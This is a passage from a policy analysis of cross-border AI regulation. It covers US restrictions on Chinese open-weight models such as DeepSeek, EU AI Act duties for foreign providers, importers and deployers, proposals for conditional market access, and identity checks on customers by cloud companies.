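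A ban on locally run weights therefore needs a different justification. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that Chinese models may have security weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. Lingua Sinica, which follows Chinese media, warns that the Chinese government's methods for guiding public opinion now extend to AI. These concerns apply wherever the model runs. But a ban on weights is harder to enforce than a ban on an app, because a local model may send no traffic to China for an employer to block.

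AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* gives the text of a US law that required the Pentagon to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, within 30 days. Contractors may not use that AI in their work for the Pentagon. The rule depends on who developed the model, so it covers even a copy on an American server with no internet connection. The Pentagon can grant waivers for purposes such as research and security testing.

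Contractors have a strong reason to comply with the ban because ignoring it could lose them their government business. But a contractor may not know whether it is using a banned model. Freshfields advises contractors to investigate a model's origin and its developer's ownership. The act also doesn't specify whether the ban covers a DeepSeek model that an American company has modified and renamed.

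Two proposals in Congress would close that gap. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a Senate draft of the next defence act that covers ten Chinese developers and any model "substantially derived" from theirs, including by distillation. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying software built on restricted models. Neither was law when Zhou wrote about them that month. Distillation would be especially hard to prove, because the new model need not contain any of the old one's weights.

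### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises its examples:

- Airbnb runs modified versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
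- DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.
- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.

Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing for the models. A government that wanted to stop the two companies from using them would have no payment to block, and it couldn't find other users by looking at spending.

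The chairs compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion program to remove. They argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because a company can adapt and rename it. The Cursor case supports this. But models seem much easier to replace than radios. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, and said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

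The report also warns that Chinese developers may charge for future versions or Beijing may restrict them. Airbnb could still use the copies it has.

According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report makes 12 recommendations. The chairs would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and would support American open-weight models as an alternative. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. A supplier could leave a model off the list, but the false list would give prosecutors evidence of deception, much as a false merchant code does in gambling.

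Chinese experts quoted in the state-run newspaper Global Times (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026) called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Their point about cost is fair, despite China's obvious interest in the outcome, because low prices are a main reason companies choose these models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who welcomed the report, expects companies to ignore security to save money.

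Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had asked Washington in August to support American open models against Chinese ones, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Meta would benefit from that support. The Trump administration was considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, a milder measure than the chairs' bans, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

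The existing restrictions have not visibly hurt the models' popularity. In October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, were Chinese. The rankings are weak evidence of whether the Pentagon's ban works, because most of OpenRouter's customers are probably not defence contractors. They also exclude requests that companies such as Airbnb handle on their own servers. Prices can distort the rankings too. Hy3 led them in July, when OpenRouter offered it free for part of the month.

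### Regulating whoever runs the model

A government can still regulate the local businesses that use an open-weight model when the developer is abroad and copies are widely available. *Global AI Governance—Part 2* (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, Oxford Business Law Blog, 2024) makes this argument. Most countries have no leading AI developer, but they all have deployers, and a regulator can penalise a local deployer without help from another government. Hacker and colleagues also expect there to be many small and medium-sized deployers, which would have less power to resist enforcement than a few giant companies. Deployers that follow the rules would have a reason to act against competitors that don't.

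They concede that foreign developers remain much harder to control and suggest that countries cooperate on technical standards for them. They also say their argument holds only if markets are competitive and regulators and courts have enough money and expertise.

The argument works well for companies like Airbnb and DoorDash, which have offices, customers and reputations to protect. All three companies in the House inquiry handed over documents and briefed the committees' staff. But competitors can report only what they can see, and Anysphere's customers did not know which model they were using. A regulator may also have thousands of small deployers to check.

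The argument applies poorly to private individuals. Someone who runs a model at home has no competitors to complain and no licence to lose, and the AI Act doesn't treat purely personal use as deployment. Authorities can prosecute a person who uses a model to harm others, as Spanish prosecutors did with the schoolchildren who made nude images of classmates, but they will usually learn of the misuse only after the harm.

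Restrictions are even harder to enforce against operators who hide their identity. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Someone willing to hack a bank is unlikely to obey a rule about which model to use, and the operators of undressing sites similarly have little reason to register with a regulator.

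An operator who wants to run Kimi K3 while staying hidden still has to find three large servers, and a cloud company could ask for identification before renting them out. Someone who only needs a model the size of Muse Glimmer can avoid that check. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling a larger model, and as developers get better at distillation, fewer people will need to rent servers from a cloud company.

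## The EU AI Act and proposals to make market access conditional

Italy's data protection authority ordered Clearview AI to appoint a representative in the EU, and Clearview ignored the order. The lawmakers who wrote the EU's AI Act wanted someone in Europe to be responsible for a foreign product before it goes on sale, so that regulators would not have to look for that person after the product had done harm. A foreign provider may need a local representative, a European dealer must check the provider's paperwork, and the customer also has duties. The most detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, for credit decisions and in some medical devices.

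### Foreign companies under the Act

Article 2 applies the Act to foreign providers and to deployers in the EU. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks.

A further clause covers providers and deployers abroad if someone uses their system's output in the EU. Without it, a European company could avoid the Act by having a contractor run a high-risk system in another country and send back only the results. But if an Indian consultancy used AI to assess job candidates for an Indian client, and the client forwarded the assessment to its Paris office, the consultancy might fall under the Act without knowing it. The clause may be narrower than this, because the Act's preamble refers to output intended for use in the EU.

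### Representatives, importers and distributors

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has written the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Article 22 sets similar rules for high-risk systems.

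A representative does not have to pay the provider's fines. Regulators can fine a high-risk provider's representative only for neglecting its own duties, and the representative may be a small firm with many clients and few assets. Representatives are more useful for supplying documents and giving early warning, since regulators can learn from a resignation which provider to investigate.

An importer is a European business that puts a system on the EU market under a foreign company's name. Before selling a high-risk system, it must check that the provider has assessed the system against the Act's requirements and appointed a representative. An importer that has reason to think the system breaks the rules may not sell it. Distributors further down the chain have lighter duties to check the paperwork. Importers and distributors can both be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

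Lawmakers took this arrangement from EU rules on physical products, which, unlike much AI, usually pass through a warehouse and a dealer. A foreign company that sells AI subscriptions directly over the internet has no importer, so its European customer may be the only other business that a regulator can hold responsible.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, shortly before they were due to apply. It said this was because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

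| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Foreign provider needs a representative |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | In force since February 2025; ban on undressing tools since 2 December 2026 | No |
| General-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 | Yes, with an exception for some open models |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-generated content | In force since 2 August 2026, with four extra months for older generators to add machine-readable marks | No |
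| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Start on 2 December 2027 | Yes, from that date |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Start on 2 August 2028 | Yes, from that date |

The duties of importers and distributors take effect at the same time as the high-risk rules, so most of the provisions meant to give regulators someone to hold responsible are not yet in force.

Even after 2027, a provider can keep selling a high-risk system to new customers in the EU without meeting the rules if it lawfully sold the same version there before they started. This exemption ends if the provider significantly changes the design, and systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company therefore has a reason to launch in November 2027 and change little afterwards. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, but the provider and the regulator could easily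 disagree about which changes are significant.

Since August, the Commission has been able to test general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

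The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for such providers. He says the AI Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative, prepared their documentation, and either signed the EU's voluntary code of practice or found another way to comply. Most of the leading models are American or Chinese, so foreign companies probably received some of these requests. But there seems to be no published case of the EU using the Act to fine a provider from outside the EU or take its product off the market.

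Member states are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point for the AI Act, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

### Orders to withdraw a product

If a provider breaks the rules on general-purpose models, the Commission can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. National authorities have similar powers over most AI systems. If a provider doesn't correct a fault in time, these authorities can ban the system from their national market, and other member states generally have to do the same unless someone objects.

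The July amendments gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI within the largest online platforms. It can now impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover until the company obeys. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day. The Office's staff may also enter a company's premises and copy its records, but only if the premises are "located in the Union".

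EU product-safety law gives regulators an option against a provider that ignores these requirements. If nothing else will remove a serious risk, they can require internet companies to restrict access to the provider's website. Some users would get around the restriction, as they have with other national blocks.

A developer that publishes an open-source model's weights under a free licence, along with information about its design and use, doesn't need a representative or most of the documentation. It still has to publish a summary of the training data and respect EU copyright law. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. AI systems released under free licences are also exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency rules.

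A model as large as Kimi K3 may well cross that threshold. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot, would then have to appoint a representative. If Moonshot refused, the Commission could order it to withdraw the model, though downloaded copies would remain.

### One recruitment tool, sold in two ways

Suppose a company in Singapore makes a tool that ranks candidates from their job applications, and a Dutch retailer wants to use it in 2028. Recruitment is among the high-risk uses whose rules start in December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The retailer could buy a subscription and have its own staff run the tool, or it could send the applications to an agency in Singapore, which would run the tool there and email back a ranking.

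| | Retailer runs the tool | Agency in Singapore sends a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the tool | Under the Act, but abroad | Under the Act, but abroad |
| Representative in the EU | Required; regulators can demand documents from it | Probably not required |
| Importer | Only if a European dealer resells the tool | None |
| Deployer | The retailer, in the Netherlands | The agency, abroad |

If a Dutch retailer uses a hiring tool from a provider in Singapore, the retailer must have a competent person oversee the tool, keep the tool's records for at least six months and tell applicants that AI is helping to choose among them. Dutch authorities may never collect a fine from the provider, but they can fine the retailer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its turnover over a tool that might cost €50,000 a year. A sensible retailer will therefore ask for the provider's compliance documents before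 using the tool, and a provider that wants Dutch customers will have to produce them.

The agency arrangement is much harder to police. Nobody has placed the tool on the EU market, so the duty to appoint a representative doesn't seem to apply. The retailer probably isn't a deployer, because the Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority, and here that is the agency. The Act would then cover the agency and the tool's provider but not the retailer, the only one of the three that Dutch regulators can reach.

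The retailer would still have to obey other laws. The GDPR makes it responsible for the applicant data it sends to Singapore. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about credit scores, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. Rejected applicants could sue the retailer for discrimination. And if the retailer set the criteria and always hired from the top of the list, a regulator could argue that it was using the tool under its own authority after all.

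The retailer might also paste the applications into a general chatbot. Under the Commission's draft guidance, according to Paul, Weiss, providers of such products will have to meet the high-risk rules themselves unless they consistently exclude high-risk uses in their contracts and marketing. A retailer that ranked candidates with a chatbot despite such an exclusion could legally become the system's provider, with all of a provider's duties. As with Tencent's licences, the contract can shift responsibility to someone else, but here that would at least be a company in the Netherlands.

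### Whether companies follow EU rules elsewhere

Companies sometimes apply EU rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect and sets out its conditions in her 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*. The EU must have a large market, strict rules and the ability to enforce them. The rules must concern something that companies can't easily move, such as consumers. And making a separate version for Europe must be impractical or too expensive. After the EU adopted the GDPR, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft followed its approach to privacy to keep access to the European market. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that the GDPR has influenced company policies or law in at least 120 countries.

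In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of the AI Act would spread in the same way. They thought large American technology companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to apply the rules outside the EU. Nobody can test that prediction properly until the high-risk rules take effect.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate code on marking AI-generated content, according to Yicai. But signing either code doesn't show that a company behaves differently outside Europe.

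Other governments have passed similar laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates "high-impact" systems and requires labels on AI-generated content (Völkerrechtsblog, *When AI Rules Diverge*, 2026). It also requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative.

The cost of making a separate version for the EU depends on the rule. A company can cheaply show a chatbot notice only to visitors from the EU, as DeepSeek does with its Italian terms. Training a second model for Europe could be very expensive, so rules on training data and safety testing are more likely to affect the model everyone uses. A company that finds these rules too burdensome can still keep the model out of Europe, as Meta did with its Llama licences.

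Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, and they point to Meta and Apple, which delayed or withheld AI products in Europe and cited legal uncertainty. But those delays are weak evidence about the AI Act itself. Apple held back Apple Intelligence features in 2024 over the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and European iPhone users got most of them about five months after Americans did. Meta's dispute with European regulators was largely about using people's posts to train AI, which the GDPR governs.

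### American pressure

Lancieri and colleagues note that a Brussels effect also depends on other governments not pushing back too hard. The United States has pushed back openly. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs on countries that fine or tax American technology companies unfairly. That August Trump also threatened to limit exports of American chips to such countries. In December, after the EU fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the US trade representative threatened European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral among others. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the United States.

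Such threats mean that enforcing an EU law can hurt European exporters that have nothing to do with AI. That could make the Commission hesitate even when it has a strong case against a company with plenty of European assets. American pressure may have contributed to the delay of the high-risk rules. But European companies had also lobbied for a delay, and the technical standards were late, so it is hard to say how much the pressure mattered. The fine on X shows that the threats had not stopped enforcement altogether.

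### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose making trade in AI depend on how well each country regulates it. Countries would set up an International AI Organization to agree on minimum safety standards and certify governments that enforce them. Members would then ban imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export AI chips to uncertified countries.

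The border of each member's market would serve the same purpose as the port. National regulators would inspect AI companies, and the international body would inspect the regulators, much as the International Maritime Organization audits flag states. Small countries could ask the body to inspect companies for them. A country that did not join would lose customers in member countries and perhaps its supply of advanced chips.

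Members could also make enforcing the trade ban a condition of certification. Governments are normally tempted to keep trading with a violator and leave others to punish it. Under this rule, a government that did so would risk losing its own certification.

Trager and colleagues support conditional market access with examples from other industries. The United States can bar airlines from countries whose governments don't meet international safety standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which grades countries' defences against money laundering, reported that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. Trager and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much money laundering this prevented. They also report that fewer planes crashed in 2019 than in 1944 despite far more passengers, but better aircraft surely explain much of that.

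Unlike an airliner, which is easy to identify when it lands, a shirt or a piece of software doesn't show which AI helped design it. Anysphere's own customers didn't know they were using a Chinese model, and customs officers wouldn't be able to tell either. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and suggest that export controls will have to evolve. Regulators could require suppliers to declare which models they used, but inspectors would often have no way to check.

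Leaving inspection to national regulators also recreates a problem from shipping. Trager and colleagues chose this design because foreign inspectors might steal a company's technical secrets. But a government that hopes its AI companies will lead the world has a reason to be lenient with them, just as a flag state has a reason to be lenient with the shipowners who pay it. In shipping, port inspectors compensate for this by examining the ship itself. The international body would mostly examine how a national regulator works, so a country with a well-run regulator could be certified even if its companies were hiding problems.

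The scheme also needs the United States and China to join. If both stayed outside, members would have to give up most of the best models or abandon the ban. Trager and colleagues expect that a few large markets could make the stricter version of the agreement fail by leaving. A smaller group of like-minded countries could start sooner, but outsiders would lose less by staying out.

Trade law is a lesser obstacle. A member might have to show the World Trade Organization that its ban was necessary and that no milder measure would do, as in Antigua's gambling case. A ban that followed agreed international standards and treated everyone alike would have a better chance than the American gambling laws did.

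### Customer checks by cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes enforcing AI rules at the data centre. Developers of the most advanced AI need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and many rent them from cloud companies. The paper recommends that these companies protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify who those customers are and what they are doing, and cut off those that break the rules.

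Under this proposal, each cloud company would check the developers who use its large data centres, as inspectors do at a port, and report to its own government. A developer from a non-member country could still rent chips in member countries if it passed the checks. If it failed, it would have to use data centres elsewhere, which might have fewer or older chips.

Cloud companies already know who pays them and how heavily their chips are being used. Heim and colleagues think the companies could probably use this information to tell whether a customer is training a large model or only running one, and how much computing power the customer has used. The companies would need access to the customer's code and data to see what data went into the model or whether the developer had tested it for dangerous abilities.

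The US Commerce Department proposed part of this scheme in January 2024. Its draft rule would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services. The reporting duty came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks came from an earlier order, which Trump signed in January 2021. The department still does not appear to have issued a final rule.

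The reporting duty would have missed most of the misuse in the earlier cases. Biden's order set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. Someone who rented three servers with 24 chips in total to run Kimi K3 would take around 330 years to reach it, assuming each chip does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and works at 40 percent of its capacity. An identity check at sign-up would apply to this customer, but the American draft covered only foreigners, and a determined foreigner could rent through an American shell company.

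Many of the largest developers own their data centres or work closely with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these developers, but a company such as Google would then be checking its own compliance. A government would need its own inspectors for such companies, or at least the power to audit their records.

Heim and colleagues warn that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments take part. American cloud companies could also lose foreign customers, including governments, that don't want an American company reporting on their work. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 has probably made those customers more wary. Chinese cloud companies already rent out computing power abroad, so customers who refuse an American identity check could go to them.
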